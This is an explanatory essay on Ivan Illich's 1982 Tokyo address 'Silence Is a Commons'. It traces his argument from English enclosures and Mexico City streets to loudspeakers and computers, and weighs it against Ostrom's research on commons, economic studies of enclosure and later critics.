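# Ivan Illich's "Silence Is a Commons" and his critique of the computer-managed society

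## What was this address, and where did it come from?

Ivan Illich's *Silence Is a Commons* is a short address about electronic technology. Illich, an Austrian-born social critic, gave it in Tokyo on 21 March 1982, at a symposium on "The Computer-Managed Society". He argued that loudspeakers and computers do to speech and silence what landowners did to English village pastures when they fenced them off. Something everyone could use by custom becomes a resource that people need permission or equipment to use, and that somebody has to manage and police. All voices once carried about equally far, but now a person needs a microphone to be heard. Illich warned that people could come to depend on machines "for speaking and for thinking" as they already depended on them for moving about.

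The text fills about five printed pages. People still read it mostly because Illich objected to how computers change the surroundings that people share, while much of the worry about them in the early 1980s concerned privacy or who would control the information. His objection would apply even if the machines worked well and belonged to the public. This has made the address easy for later critics of digital technology to take up, long after the equipment of 1982 became obsolete.

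### Illich before 1982

Illich was born in Vienna in 1926 and died in 2002. He studied crystallography in Florence, theology and philosophy in Rome and medieval history in Salzburg, became a Catholic priest, and later chose to give up priestly work. In the early 1970s he ran a documentation centre in Cuernavaca, Mexico, and from there published the books that made him famous: *Deschooling Society* (1971), *Energy and Equity* (1974) and *Medical Nemesis* (1975). In all three, he argued that large institutions begin to defeat their own purpose once they grow past a certain point. He argued that modern medicine makes people ill and that schooling teaches them to mistake certificates for learning. For transport, he divided the distance a typical American man drove each year by the hours the man gave to his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and got a speed below five miles an hour.

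Illich's claims were often stranger than the summaries of them. In Willem Oltmans (1973), *Seicho no genkai o meguru sekai chishikijin 71-nin no shogen*, a Japanese collection of interviews on the limits to growth, an interviewer told him that, according to new American research, unequal schooling did not explain unequal incomes. Illich replied that he had never said it did. He was more concerned with the effects of school as a ritual than with its effects as a cause. He took the same approach in the Tokyo address, where he said less about what computers do for their users than about what people come to take for granted once computers are everywhere.

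The address draws on the idea of a *convivial tool*, from Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). A convivial tool is one that people can use for their own purposes, as often or as seldom as they like, without being managed by experts or by the tool itself. Illich used "tool" broadly, for institutions and systems as well as for hammers. A bicycle is convivial. So, in his view, was the telephone, because anyone with a coin could call whomever they chose and no official could decide what they said to each other. An electronic device could therefore pass his test in 1973, nine years before the address.

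The other idea is *radical monopoly*. An ordinary monopoly exists when one company sells all the cars, while a radical monopoly exists when cars of any make shut out other ways of getting around. Planners spread a city out to suit drivers. Shops and jobs move further apart, and heavy traffic makes the streets dangerous to cross, so people who would happily walk have to buy a ride instead. Neither competition between carmakers nor public ownership of the car factories helps. In *Gender* (1982), Illich traced radical monopoly back to the loss of commons, using the pedestrian's customary right of way as his example. The Tokyo address belongs to this later stage of his thinking, when his old argument about oversized tools had become an argument about shared surroundings.

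Other people were already applying Illich's earlier ideas to computers. John Barber's thesis *Conviviality*, written at Simon Fraser University, used Illich's word as a concept for the individual in the "information society". Barber signed it in November 1983, around the time the address first appeared in English.

### The Tokyo symposium

The *Asahi Shimbun*, one of Japan's largest daily newspapers, hosted the meeting as part of a forum called "Science and Man". Illich credited the theme to "Mr. Tsuru", the economist Shigeto Tsuru, who had done much to make pollution a subject for economics in Japan. Illich took the theme as a warning. He congratulated the newspaper on making its more than seven million readers aware that machines were encroaching on how they behaved, and he hoped that Japan, "the capital of electronics", would show the world how a people could limit its use of such devices.

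He also named three Japanese colleagues who, he said, had taught him what he knew about the country. Yoshikazu Sakamoto was a political scientist who worked on peace and disarmament. Jun Ui was an engineer and a leading campaigner against industrial pollution. Yoshiro Tamanoi (the printed text has "Joshiro") was an economist interested in ecology. He and Akira Kurihara translated Illich's *Shadow Work*, which came out in Japanese in the same year as the address. Illich presented the address as a continuation of his conversation with these three men, and their interests help to explain why a talk on computers is largely about land and streets. He proposed to treat electronic management as a matter of *political ecology*, by which he meant that the public, and not experts alone, should judge how technical decisions change the human environment.

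Illich had spoken in Japan before. His collection of talks, *In the Mirror of the Past*, includes an opening address to the Asian Peace Research Association in Yokohama in December 1980.

Illich had thirteen minutes left after his greetings in Tokyo, and he was speaking English to a Japanese audience through an interpreter, a Mr. Muramatsu. He joked that if he had been a pupil of the poet Basho, he might have put his whole distinction between a commons and a resource into seventeen syllables. The distinction was hard to explain in English, because he believed the language had lost the ability to express it during the previous hundred years. He relied instead on the Japanese word *iriai*, the customary right of villagers to use shared land, which his Japanese friends had told him was close to the old meaning of "commons". The address was an opening speech, meant to start a discussion, and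 he would not have had time for much of the evidence or qualification a reader might want.

Almost everything known about the occasion comes from Illich's own words. No Japanese record of the symposium has come to light, and little is known about the other speakers, the discussion that followed or the reception in Japan. The theme probably translates *kanri shakai*, or "managed society", a phrase Japanese social critics then used for a country in which companies, schools and government offices administer more and more of ordinary life. It is unclear how far the organisers had that debate in mind.

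By the time Illich spoke, Japanese planners had been promising a computerised future for a decade. As Jean Lohisse recounts in *Informational Artefact or Enslaved Communication*, the Japan Computer Usage Development Institute announced in 1972 that a "society of information" would arrive by 2000. By the mid-1980s Japanese academics were listing its problems. Shigeru Taniguchi's *On Industrial Society (2) Information Society and Man* (1985) identified three main ones: the confusion that new media caused, the threat to privacy from computer files on individuals, and the manipulation of information by a government with power over the mass media. Illich's subject was therefore familiar to a Japanese audience, but his approach was less so, since none of Taniguchi's problems concerns the loss of a shared silence.

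### From speech to print

Writers date the address differently because it exists in several printings. Illich gave it in Tokyo in 1982. It appeared in the Winter 1983 issue of *CoEvolution Quarterly*, a Californian magazine, and most people who date it to 1983 are citing that printing. Illich (1992), *Silence is a Commons*, is the text reprinted in *In the Mirror of the Past*, where it is described as "opening remarks" and carries the original Tokyo date. That collection also contains *I Too Have Decided to Keep Silent*, a statement Illich read out and distributed at a Protestant church congress in Hanover in June 1983. Readers sometimes confuse the two because of their titles, but silence in the Hanover statement is a refusal to argue about nuclear weapons, while in the Tokyo address it is the quiet in which people can hear one another.

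*CoEvolution Quarterly* was an odd place to publish an attack on computers. Stewart Brand had founded it in 1974 with money from his *Whole Earth Catalog*, a bestselling guide to tools and books for people who wanted to do things for themselves. It took no advertising and had a circulation of about 30,000. *News That Stayed News* (1986), Art Kleiner and Brand's anthology from the magazine, includes an issue-by-issue history, and computers appear throughout it. The magazine began a section on personal computers in 1975, which Kleiner believed was the first such coverage in any general-interest magazine. In the summer of 1983, two issues before Illich's piece, Brand announced a catalogue and a quarterly review of personal-computer software, with a $1.3 million advance from Doubleday. He had to pay market salaries to hire editors for them, which ended the magazine's rule that all staff earned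 the same wage.

Brand nonetheless admired Illich and published his work. The magazine had printed a 27-page essay of his in 1980, when Illich wrote that no other journal would bring him such a "motley readership of unusual critics", and *CoEvolution Quarterly* (1984) carried another of his pieces, "Dwelling", in the issue after the address. In his note to the 1986 reprint, Brand called him "civilization's best critic". Kleiner and Brand chose the contents of that anthology, including "Silence Is a Commons", by arguing over a computer network, the kind of system the address warns against. Brand also published other criticism of computers. When the magazine became *Whole Earth Review* (1984), its first issue opened with a long special section called "Computers as Poison", in which the critic Jerry Mander set out six "grave doubts" about computers. A shorter section, "Computers as Tools", followed.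 Illich's address thus reached readers who were curious about computers and used to seeing people argue about them.

The best-known sentence attached to the piece compares the effect of computers on communication to that of fences on pastures and cars on streets. Writers regularly quote it as Illich's, but it does not appear in the speech. In the version that circulates online, it sits between the title and his name, where a magazine would put a line to draw readers in, and Kleiner and Brand's reprint omits it. Both facts suggest that an editor at *CoEvolution Quarterly* wrote it, though Illich could have supplied or approved it, and its authorship remains unsettled. It is a fair summary, since the speech moves from pastures to streets to electronics.

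The body of the text also differs between copies in small ways that change the sense, so it helps to compare them before quoting. In the online version, enclosure "underlines" a community's local autonomy, while the 1986 reprint has "undermines", which is plainly the right word. In the passage on the old streets of Mexico City, the reprint has "Such roads were built for people", while the online version has "were not built for people". Here the online version fits better, since Illich went on to say that such streets came about through people living there.

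A note at the end of the online version describes the ideas as part of a book in progress, *The History of Scarcity*. Illich seems never to have finished it. The book is missing from the publisher's list of his works printed with his collected addresses, and the 1986 reprint of the address already omitted any mention of it. Parts of the project survive in *Gender*, where Illich wrote that he wanted to clarify the concepts a history of scarcity would need, and where he defined "commons" in nearly the same words as in the Tokyo address. The address is therefore a fragment of a larger argument, and some of its boldest statements about the past lack the historical work he meant to support them with.

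### The English enclosures

Illich based his comparison on the history of the English commons. In much of medieval and early modern England, villagers farmed large open fields divided into strips held by different families, with pasture, woodland and waste around them. The land usually had an owner, often the lord of the manor, but other people had rights to graze animals on the pasture and on the stubble after harvest, gather firewood, cut peat for fuel, fish, or feed pigs on acorns in the woods. These rights belonged to particular people, often the occupiers of certain cottages or farms, and village custom or the manor court limited how many animals each could graze. Poorer families without any legal right often used the common too, because nobody stopped them. Enclosure ended these arrangements. Owners consolidated the scattered strips into compact farms, divided up the common, abolished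 the shared rights, and hedged or fenced the land as exclusive private property. Some landlords did this to raise sheep in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and many villages enclosed by private agreement. From the mid-eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century, landowners usually enclosed land through an act of Parliament, under which commissioners surveyed a parish and divided the land among those who could prove a claim. Parliament passed more than 5,000 such acts between 1604 and 1914, covering about 6.8 million acres, roughly a fifth of England. A smallholder with a proven right might receive a plot too small to keep a cow on and a bill for fencing it, while a family that had used the common only by habit generally received nothing.

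## How does the argument get from pastures to computers?

Illich began with machines and turned to pastures later. He said that machines that "ape people" were spreading into every part of life and making people behave like machines. In his view, electronic devices force people to communicate with them, and with each other, on the machine's terms, and whatever does not fit the machine's logic disappears from the culture. He gave no example, but one would be an office that accepts applications only through a computer form. An applicant whose circumstances match none of the options has to pick one anyway, and in time people learn to describe themselves by the options.

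Illich then made a bolder claim about psychology, that people in "programmed environments" become "indolent, impotent, narcissistic and apolitical" until they can no longer govern themselves and demand that somebody manage them. He attributed this to "observations", but did not say who had made them or what counted as a programmed environment. The claim explains why he thought the subject was political, but he hardly used it again. His main argument is about what devices do to everyone's surroundings, including those of people who never use them, and it depends on a distinction about land.

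### Commons and resources

Illich defined a commons as the part of the environment that lies beyond people's own thresholds and outside their possessions, but that they have a recognised claim to use. They use it to support their households, not to make goods for sale. Custom determines who may pass, fish, hunt, graze animals or gather wood and medicinal plants. People rarely wrote these rules down, he said, partly because what the rules protected was too complex to "fit into paragraphs". The same part of the environment becomes a resource when people treat it as an input for producing commodities.

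Illich's example was an oak tree. In summer it shades the shepherd and his flock. The neighbouring peasants' pigs get the acorns, and the village widows get the dry branches for fuel. In spring people decorate the church with some of its fresh twigs, and at sunset the village assembly may meet there. Illich said that such a thing was limited and the community needed it to survive, but that people did not perceive it as scarce "in a strictly economic sense".

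An oak drops only so many acorns, but they are not scarce as economists use the word, which is for things that people could put to several competing uses and have to give up one use to get another. Illich described scarcity this way in CBC's *Part Moon Part Travelling Salesman* (1989), a series of radio conversations with the Canadian broadcaster David Cayley, where he spoke of means that people can use for "two or several alternative ends". The villagers face no such choice about the oak, because custom has already settled who gets what and the uses barely interfere with each other. The widow does not bid against the shepherd, and nobody works out whether the acorns would earn more sold at market than fed to pigs.

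If the owner begins to think of the tree as timber, the shade, the acorns, the firewood and the meeting place become reasons against felling it, and somebody has to decide whether they are worth more than the planks. The tree still drops as many acorns as before, but it has become scarce because people now treat it differently.

Illich owed much of this to Karl Polanyi, an economic historian who argued that societies organised around markets are recent and unusual. Illich told Cayley he had learned from Polanyi that prices don't naturally move with supply and demand. Aristotle was shocked when decent Athenians behaved like sausage sellers, who charged more when sausages were running out. Illich came to think of a culture as an arrangement for limiting that sort of trade, for instance to a market that opens at six on Saturday morning and closes at noon.

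A commons in this sense has many rules, since only certain people may use each part of the oak. Something publicly owned can still be a resource rather than a commons, such as a state forest that officials manage for timber.

### Enclosure as a change of attitude

Illich said that when he mentioned the commons to European students, they immediately thought of the English enclosures, which enriched the lords and drove peasants into wage labour. He did not dispute this history, but he thought the students were missing that enclosure also brought "a new ecological order". Before enclosure, most people could get most of their living from their surroundings without going to market. Afterwards, the environment mainly served enterprises, which paid people to turn it into goods that those people then had to buy.

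Enclosure therefore changed both who controlled the land and what it was for. Illich said that for almost a hundred years most political parties had attacked the concentration of resources in private hands. In doing so, they accepted that the pasture was there for production and argued only about who should control it and benefit from it. If a socialist government takes over a sheep farm, the profit from the wool becomes public, but the villagers still cannot keep a cow there. This is why he said that anticapitalist politics had "bolstered the legitimacy of transforming commons into resources".

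Illich thought officials and professionals gained from enclosure as much as capitalists did. While villagers can feed and warm themselves from the common, they have little need for experts. Once they lose it, officials can accurately describe the village as unable to look after itself. Illich saw most citizens' movements of his day as a revolt against this dependence by people who did not want to live purely as consumers.

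In *Shadow Work*, a collection of essays written shortly before the address, Illich (1981) laid out the same idea as three axes of political choice. The first covers ownership and authority, from right to left. The second covers technology, from "hard" to "soft", or roughly from nuclear reactors to windmills. The third runs from a society where people find satisfaction in having things to one where they find it in doing things, using surroundings they share. A country could nationalise its factories and run them on sunlight while its people went on buying everything they needed. Illich held that only some kinds of economic growth threaten the biosphere but that all growth threatens the commons.

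### The streets of Mexico City

Illich said that roads illustrated the change of attitude better than grassland did. Only twenty years earlier, in the old parts of Mexico City, people sat in the street to sell vegetables and charcoal. Others put out chairs and drank coffee or tequila, or met to choose a neighbourhood headman or settle the price of a donkey. Children played in the gutter, and people could still get through on foot. In the new parts of the city, the streets were for vehicles, and people on foot were barely tolerated unless on their way to a bus stop.

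The example of the streets does not depend on a change of owner. The old uses could share the space because everybody moved slowly or stayed put. Fast traffic cannot share it that way, because anyone who sits down in the street is an obstacle and may be run over. People also lost some of their power to move, since they could now get about only when "strapped down" and carried. Illich called this a radical monopoly in his earlier books.

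In *Shadow Work*, Illich added that children had once learned in the streets most of what they needed for life. Planners straightened the streets for traffic long before there were enough schools to take the children, so for a time the children had neither the street nor a school to learn in.

### The loudspeaker on Brač

Illich then admitted that his hosts had come to hear about electronics, "not grassland and roads". He introduced the subject with a story from his infancy. A month after his birth in Vienna, his family sent him by train and ship to the Dalmatian island of Brač to be blessed by his grandfather. The family had lived in the same house there for some five hundred years. Venetian doges, Ottoman sultans, Austrian emperors and Yugoslav kings had ruled the coast in turn, but the house kept its olive-wood rafters and people still pressed wine in the same vats. News came twice a month.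 This history suits his argument because most of the commons survived the changes of rule.

The first loudspeaker on the island of Brač arrived in 1926, on the same boat as the infant Illich. Until then, Illich said, men and women had spoken with "more or less equally powerful voices". From then on, whose voice would carry depended on access to a microphone, and silence became "a resource for which loudspeakers compete".

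Many people can talk at once in a quiet village square, because each conversation uses up only a little of the quiet. An amplified voice uses all of it, and two loudspeakers drown each other out. Quiet then becomes scarce in the economist's sense, and somebody has to decide who may fill it. An unaided voice no longer reaches its listeners. Illich compared this to the enclosures, which had raised the nation's output by stopping individual peasants from keeping a few sheep. He could therefore accept that a loudspeaker reaches more people and still count it as a loss.

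In this part of the speech, Illich moved quickly between three different things he called commons. Silence is the quiet itself, the commons of speech is the condition in which people can make themselves heard without a device, and language is the stock of words and ways of talking that people share. A village can lose one and keep the others. A noisy sawmill would spoil the quiet but make everyone equally hard to hear, and a tyrant could forbid people to speak in a quiet square. A loudspeaker ends the quiet, and it damages the commons of speech because only some people have one. It is harder to see why it should also turn language from "a local commons into a national resource for communication", as Illich said it did, since a villager with a microphone could presumably go on talking in dialect.

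"Silence" also has two meanings in the address. In the Brač story, it is the quiet that lets anyone be heard, so Illich could say that people without a loudspeaker "now are silenced". A few sentences later, it is a condition in which people become themselves by attending to others. Illich called this silence "necessary for the emergence of persons" and credited the idea to "western and eastern tradition alike" without naming a text.

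The second meaning was an old one for Illich. His *Missionary Silence* (1960), which he gave to his first trainees at Cuernavaca in 1961, later appeared as "The Eloquence of Silence". He wrote there that people convey much more to one another through silence than in words, in a passage quoted in Via Negativa's *Compulsive blessings and the silence beyond words* (2005), an online selection of quotations from him. Elsewhere in the essay, he wrote that adults who learn a new language go through "a deep experience of poverty, of weakness and of dependence" on other people's goodwill. Lee Hoinacki, who studied at his language institute in Puerto Rico and became a close friend, told CBC that Illich attached great importance to the silence of a newcomer who cannot yet say anything.

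Illich's defence of silent protest against nuclear missiles combines the two meanings. He told Cayley that a Turkish washerwoman and a university professor who stand side by side in silence make exactly the same statement, but that once they have to explain themselves, the protest belongs to the educated.

### How language became a commodity

*Shadow Work* supplies the history of language that the address lacks. Illich began this history with Antonio de Nebrija, a Spanish scholar whose grammar, the first of a modern European language, was printed in 1492, fifteen days after Columbus sailed. When Nebrija showed a draft to Queen Isabella, she asked what use it was, and Illich took her to mean that her subjects already had full command of their own speech. In his introduction, Nebrija answered that this speech was "loose and unruly" and that people were wasting their leisure on printed novels.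 He argued that a fixed Castilian would preserve the record of her deeds and that she could teach it to the peoples she conquered.

Illich read the petition as a plan to enclose speech. Nebrija treated everyday speech as "a resource to be mined". The state would take people's words, make them into a standard language and require people to learn it. Illich called this taught language the first specifically modern commodity.

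Vernacular speech is language that people pick up from those around them without paid teachers. Illich had a goldsmith friend in Timbuktu who spoke Songhay at home, listened to Bambara on the radio and prayed in Arabic. The man also got by in two trade languages and in French from his army days. Nobody had formally taught him any of these languages. In rich countries, by contrast, teachers, advertisers, broadcasters and officials now earn their living by producing speech. Illich said words were one of the two largest categories of goods in the national product, although he admitted he did not know how much Americans spent on producing them.

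Illich wrote that when educators, politicians and entertainers bring loudspeakers to villages in Mexico, India and China, the poor lose "the silence out of which vernacular language arises", while the rich can still buy quiet. This supplies a step missing from the Brač story. The people who bring the loudspeakers usually speak the standard language, and they talk over the conversations from which children would have learned the local one. But if the enclosure of language began with Nebrija, a loudspeaker in 1926 could only have hastened it.

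Illich was also more careful about printing than he later was about loudspeakers. He used an estimate that about a third of the books printed in Europe before 1500 were in vernacular languages. Schools and governments later used printing to spread standard languages, but he insisted that the press had not made this inevitable, and that only "a debilitated imagination" would think so. In his Tokyo talk, he did not consider whether a village might find its own uses for a microphone.

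### Machines for thinking, and the police

Illich went straight from the loudspeaker to "new, electronic devices and systems", which he said threatened commons that were "more subtle and more intimate to our being" than grassland or roads, and at least as valuable as silence. He warned that people could come to depend on machines for speaking and thinking as they did for moving, though he did not claim that this had happened. People in the new Mexico City could still walk, but walking no longer got them where they had to go. Likewise, people might keep the ability to speak and think for themselves but find it of little use in a society arranged around machines.

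Illich thought the matter was urgent because "commons can exist without police, but resources cannot". He did not explain why, but the claim follows from the idea of scarcity. The people who use an oak know one another's claims, and custom is enough to uphold them. When users compete for something scarce, somebody has to settle their disputes and keep others out. Traffic police became necessary when the street changed from a commons into a resource. He said computers would need police too, "in ever more subtle forms", but he did not describe those forms. He may have meant managers as well as officers. C4SS's *The Thought of Ivan Illich*, a libertarian study of his work, quotes his earlier remark that the more vehicles displace people, "the more traffic managers will be needed".

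Illich also said that resources need police "by definition". If so, the claim is partly about how he used the word, and something people shared without policing would not count as a resource. He further claimed that a resource is harder to turn back into a commons once police defend it. This second claim is about the world and could prove false. It was also his reason for calling the defence of the remaining commons the crucial public task of the 1980s.

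As a remedy, Illich proposed "a new politics of self-limitation in the field of communication". He wanted a people to decide together how widely machines should be used, but he did not say which devices to limit, by how much or through what kind of law. *Shadow Work* gives a better idea of what he had in mind. Austrians had voted in a referendum against starting up a finished nuclear power station, and Americans were going to court to stop highways and dams. Illich described such people as setting "negative design criteria" for technology, meaning that the public rules out what a technology must not do and leaves the rest open. He did not advocate a return to the Brač of 1926. In the same book he called the wish to go back to a traditional way of life "sentimental and destructive", and he praised people who used modern tools to depend less on the market.

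### The argument in outline

The argument of the address, with its unstated steps filled in, runs as follows:

1. A commons is a part of the environment that people use by custom for subsistence and do not perceive as scarce. It becomes a resource when people treat it as a scarce input for production.
2. This change makes people depend on products and managers for things they used to do themselves, whoever owns the resource.
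3. English pastures and the streets of Mexico City both went through it.
4. Silence, speech and language are also commons.
5. The loudspeaker turned them into resources, much as the car did with the street.
6. Computers and other electronic devices can do the same to these commons, and to people's ability to think for themselves.
7. Resources need police, and a resource under police protection is hard to turn back into a commons.
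8. People who depend on machines and managers in order to speak and think cannot govern themselves.

Therefore, a people that wants to remain self-governing must set political limits on electronic devices, and must do so soon.

More than half of the speech explains the commons and describes land and roads. Apart from the title of the symposium, Illich used the word "computer" only once, in the sentence about police. The step from loudspeakers to computers therefore rests almost entirely on analogy. In the pasture, the street and the village square, people share a limited space, a newcomer fills it, and those who cannot join in lose what they had. Illich never said what shared space computers would fill, or how they would fill it.

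Illich's other remarks suggest two possible answers. In *Shadow Work*, he complained that machines exchanging data with one another took up about three-quarters of New York's telephone lines, which the company held under a franchise meant to guarantee access for people. He gave no source for the figure, but the case closely resembles the street, with machines crowding people out of something they had shared. More lines would solve the crowding, but not his further complaint that the remaining conversations were filling up with "robot-like stock phrases". That complaint is closer to the opening of the Tokyo address, where people still talk to each other but on the machine's terms.

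## Does the argument hold up?

Bob Corbett and Harry Cleaver criticised Illich's other work, not this address. The scholars of common land were not writing about Illich, and their findings pose a difficulty for the address only when the two are read together.

### Commons and their police

Illich's reason for urgency was his claim that commons can exist without police, which is the claim that later research most undermines. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had kept going for generations. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, found that the lasting ones had people who watched the users and punished offenders. Her conclusions, as listed in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, include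 monitors who check both the state of the land or water and how people behave on it, and penalties that vary with the seriousness of the offence.

One of Ostrom's cases was *iriai*, which Illich had offered his Japanese audience as the nearest thing to a commons. She relied on Margaret McKean, a political scientist who also wrote the chapter on Japan's traditional common lands in *Making the Commons Work*. Village guards, known as detectives, looked for people taking wood or grass without permission. According to extracts from Ostrom's book in Rosano's online journal, a detective could demand cash and sake from anyone he caught and keep both for himself. The village kept the illegal harvest and held the offender's equipment and horse until he paid a fine.

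Illich may have meant police from outside the community. He said in the address that customary law "exacted" respect for the commons, so he hardly thought the rules enforced themselves. Ostrom's monitors, including the detectives who drank their neighbours' sake, differed from traffic police because they were either users of the commons or at least partly answerable to those users. This leaves a weaker claim, that people who share a commons can enforce its rules themselves while a resource needs officials. Even this has exceptions. The fishermen of Alanya in Turkey, another of Ostrom's cases, sell their catch, which makes their fishing ground a resource in Illich's sense, but they share out the fishing spots by lot and deal with cheats among themselves.

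Illich's claim that policing makes a commons hard to recover is also doubtful, since *iriai* land remained common through centuries of guards and fines. According to The Japan Times' *Fuji meet wrestles with issues common to commons worldwide* (2013), about half of Japan's forests and grasslands were commons between 1603 and 1867, compared with about a tenth in 2013. Government seizure and privatisation caused much of the decline, which supports Illich's general account of enclosure more than his remark about police.

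The Japanese history also raises a problem for Illich's definition, under which people did not perceive a commons as scarce in the economist's sense. According to *The Medieval Origins of Common Land in Japan*, villagers in central Japan began to regulate their uncultivated land in the fourteenth century because it was running short as the population grew and farmers ploughed more of it. They could use the same hillside for crops or for firewood, the kind of choice Illich thought a commons spared people. His definition may still describe how villagers saw the land a few generations later, once custom had settled how it was used. But in that case, a commons is one way of dealing with scarcity, and people can set one up on purpose.

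### What enclosure did to output and to people

Illich granted that enclosure raised the nation's output. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, estimated by how much. Landowners petitioned Parliament where they expected to gain, so a simple comparison of enclosed parishes with the rest would have been misleading. But enclosure also depended on procedure. A committee made up mostly of local members of Parliament checked each enclosure bill against a long list of formal requirements, and bills often failed on these. For each parish, the economists calculated how often petitions succeeded in nearby parishes that would have faced similar committees. A high success rate made enclosure more likely for reasons that should have had little to do with the parish's own soil.

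Their main sample covered about 3,641 parishes, of which 1,163 had enclosed by act of Parliament, and they measured the results around 1830. Enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 per cent in parishes where the odds of getting a bill through determined whether they enclosed by act. Many others had already enclosed privately and had less to gain, and the estimated average effect across all parishes was 75 to 78 per cent smaller, a gain of roughly 10 per cent. In a separate comparison of individual plots, rents rose by about a quarter.

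Enclosed parishes also had better roads, and their farmers sowed more turnips and rotated crops in ways that restored the soil. In an open field, neighbours with different interests had to agree before anyone could farm this way. Heldring and colleagues concluded that the old collective arrangements had not managed the land efficiently. That should trouble anyone who takes Ostrom's long-lived commons as proof that commons work well. They also warned that their figures do not isolate the effect of private ownership, because enclosure changed so much at once.

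Enclosure also increased inequality. The economists measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all holdings are worth the same and approaches 1 when one holding has nearly all the value. The coefficient rose by 0.22 from an already high average of 0.74. Earlier research on Northamptonshire, cited in a Cato Institute brief (2023), found that the number of small landowners fell by 21 per cent in parishes that enclosed and did not change in those that didn't. More people left enclosed parishes, and they were more likely than other migrants to go to industrial districts, but no more likely to work in manufacturing. Illich's students, who thought first of peasants driven into wage labour, were therefore partly right.

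None of this measures what Illich thought the students had missed. Wheat yields don't include the milk from a cow on the common or the sticks a widow burned, which nobody sold. A parish could grow much more wheat while its cottagers had to buy things they used to gather. To test his claim, one would need to know how much of a household's living came from the common before enclosure and how much it had to buy afterwards. His claim could prove wrong in places where the common had never supplied much. He also spoke as though most of the environment had been commons until enclosure. According to an essay for the Hoover Institution, only a little over one-third of English parishes still farmed open fields and commons in 1750, so the famous acts of Parliament came late in the process.

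Illich would probably have refused to weigh the extra wheat against the lost independence. In his view, people who weigh the value of an oak's shade against that of its timber have already turned the oak into a resource. But he also wanted the public to decide which electronic devices to limit, and it is hard to see how they could do that without weighing gains against losses.

### Whose voice carried on Brač?

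The claim that men and women on Brač had "more or less equally powerful voices" before 1926 is roughly true of how loudly they could speak, but much less plausible of whose words counted. A priest spoke from a pulpit to people who were not supposed to answer. Women in Yugoslavia could not vote until 1945. Anyone who could read an official letter had an advantage over a neighbour who had to ask what was in it. Whoever controlled the church bell could also send a signal further than any voice carried.

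Illich knew this. In *Tools for Conviviality*, he wrote that in the past "convivial life for some inevitably demanded the servitude of others". He added that people in preindustrial societies had about equal physical power but were not equally free to use it. He makes the same point about speech in his remark about the washerwoman and the professor, since the professor can take over the protest without a microphone.

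His claim is therefore most defensible as a claim about reach. Villagers could ignore a poor woman, but she could make herself heard across the square until the loudspeaker arrived. Losing that ability is a real loss, though a smaller one than losing a "proper and equal voice".

Amplification can also help people whom nobody listened to before. If a meeting passes one microphone round the hall, a woman with a weak voice gets as much volume as the man who used to shout her down. Illich could answer that microphones usually go to people who already have power, which was probably true of Brač in 1926, but sharing the equipment would solve that problem. His stronger argument is about the loss of quiet, because giving every household a loudspeaker would make the square noisier.

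Illich is the only known source for the story of the island's first loudspeaker, and he was about a month old when it arrived. His argument depends little on the date or the boat, since loudspeakers did reach quiet places at some point, but the story is weak evidence of how the islanders talked before and after.

### Telephones, learning webs and the internet

A loudspeaker sends sound in one direction, but people on a computer network can answer. Eleven years before Tokyo, Illich had wanted to use computers for this reason. In *Deschooling Society* he proposed replacing schools with "learning webs", including a computer that matched people with a shared interest. A user would send in a name, an address and a description of an activity, such as discussing a particular book. The computer would send back the names and addresses of everyone who had entered the same description. People could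 use the service by ordinary post, though big cities could have typewriter terminals.

Illich wanted computer matching for a reason close to his later complaint about the loudspeaker. Institutions had become far better at reaching people than individuals were at being heard, he wrote, and the media listened to individuals only when they were "salable news". Computer matching would let anyone call a meeting as easily as the village bell once had. To those who found a computer too impersonal for this, he replied that people who have never lived near each other may have more to share than people who grew up together, as pilgrims and monks had long known. New Scare City's *Breakdown of schools and cybernetics* (2011), a post on a blog devoted to Illich, remarks on how much of the essay's vocabulary came from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which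 Illich later turned against.

*Tools for Conviviality* explains why Illich could like some electronic devices and fear others. He did not object to the telephone, because callers controlled how they used it, and if computers tied up the lines he blamed the phone company. He was harder on broadcasting, and classed powerful long-range transmitters with strip mines as tools that do harm whoever owns them. He would tolerate television, although it let a few people decide what everyone else saw, as long as it did not force the population to become spectators. By this standard, a loudspeaker belongs with broadcasting, and a computer network that lets people write to whomever they like belongs with the telephone. "Silence Is a Commons" groups computers with the loudspeaker instead, without giving a reason.

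By 1987 his objection had changed. *La alfabetidad informática y el sueño cibernético* (Illich, 1987) is the Spanish text of a Washington lecture called "Computer Literacy and the Cybernetic Dream". In it he discussed the computer as a metaphor, a picture of the mind that people come to apply to themselves, and set aside what computers do as tools and what they do to social relations. He borrowed a story from the writer Morris Berman about Susan, a high-school teacher in Florida, and her pupil Frank. Frank brings her an essay on famine south of the Sahara that he has assembled from data banks. She asks him what he feels about it, and he doesn't understand the question, because he treats words as units of information to put in order, while for Susan they lead to what somebody feels and means.

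This anecdote is second-hand, and teenagers gave teachers that kind of answer long before data banks existed. It does show how Illich's worry had shifted from loudspeakers, which drown people out, to a loss like Frank's, which quiet would not restore. Still, Illich was not asking people to avoid computers. He knew many people like Susan who reacted to any mention of computers as fundamentalists did to communism, and he recommended that they play with the machines a little to keep their balance.

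Illich was ruder in a 1995 profile by Marilyn Snell in the American magazine *Utne Reader*. He contrasted the monk Hugh of St Victor, who savoured a page word by word, with modern reading, which he said was heading towards "masturbation in hyperspace". Corbett (1995), in *Ivan Illich denounces the internet*, replied as a disappointed admirer. Corbett, who taught philosophy of education, had just put ten students online to experience the learning webs for themselves. To him the internet was "the radical dream come true". He could talk to people there and judge them by what they wrote, without being influenced by their age, colour, religion, education or looks. If he was right, the network came closer than Brač had to giving people an equal voice.

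Corbett complained that the profile didn't properly explain Illich's reasons, beyond his repeated insistence that friends must meet face to face. He also conceded that the learning webs were mainly meant to bring together people who lived near one another, which helps Illich's case. The computer in the 1971 scheme only supplied an address, and the scheme was not a plan for teaching by machine. In a talk from 1971 or 1972, transcribed in New Scare City's *Overgrowth* (2013), Illich said he wanted to "destroy within society the need for education". He feared that teachers would leave the classroom and "bother us like mosquitos" for the rest of our lives, and he would have seen an online course that ends with a certificate as an example of this.

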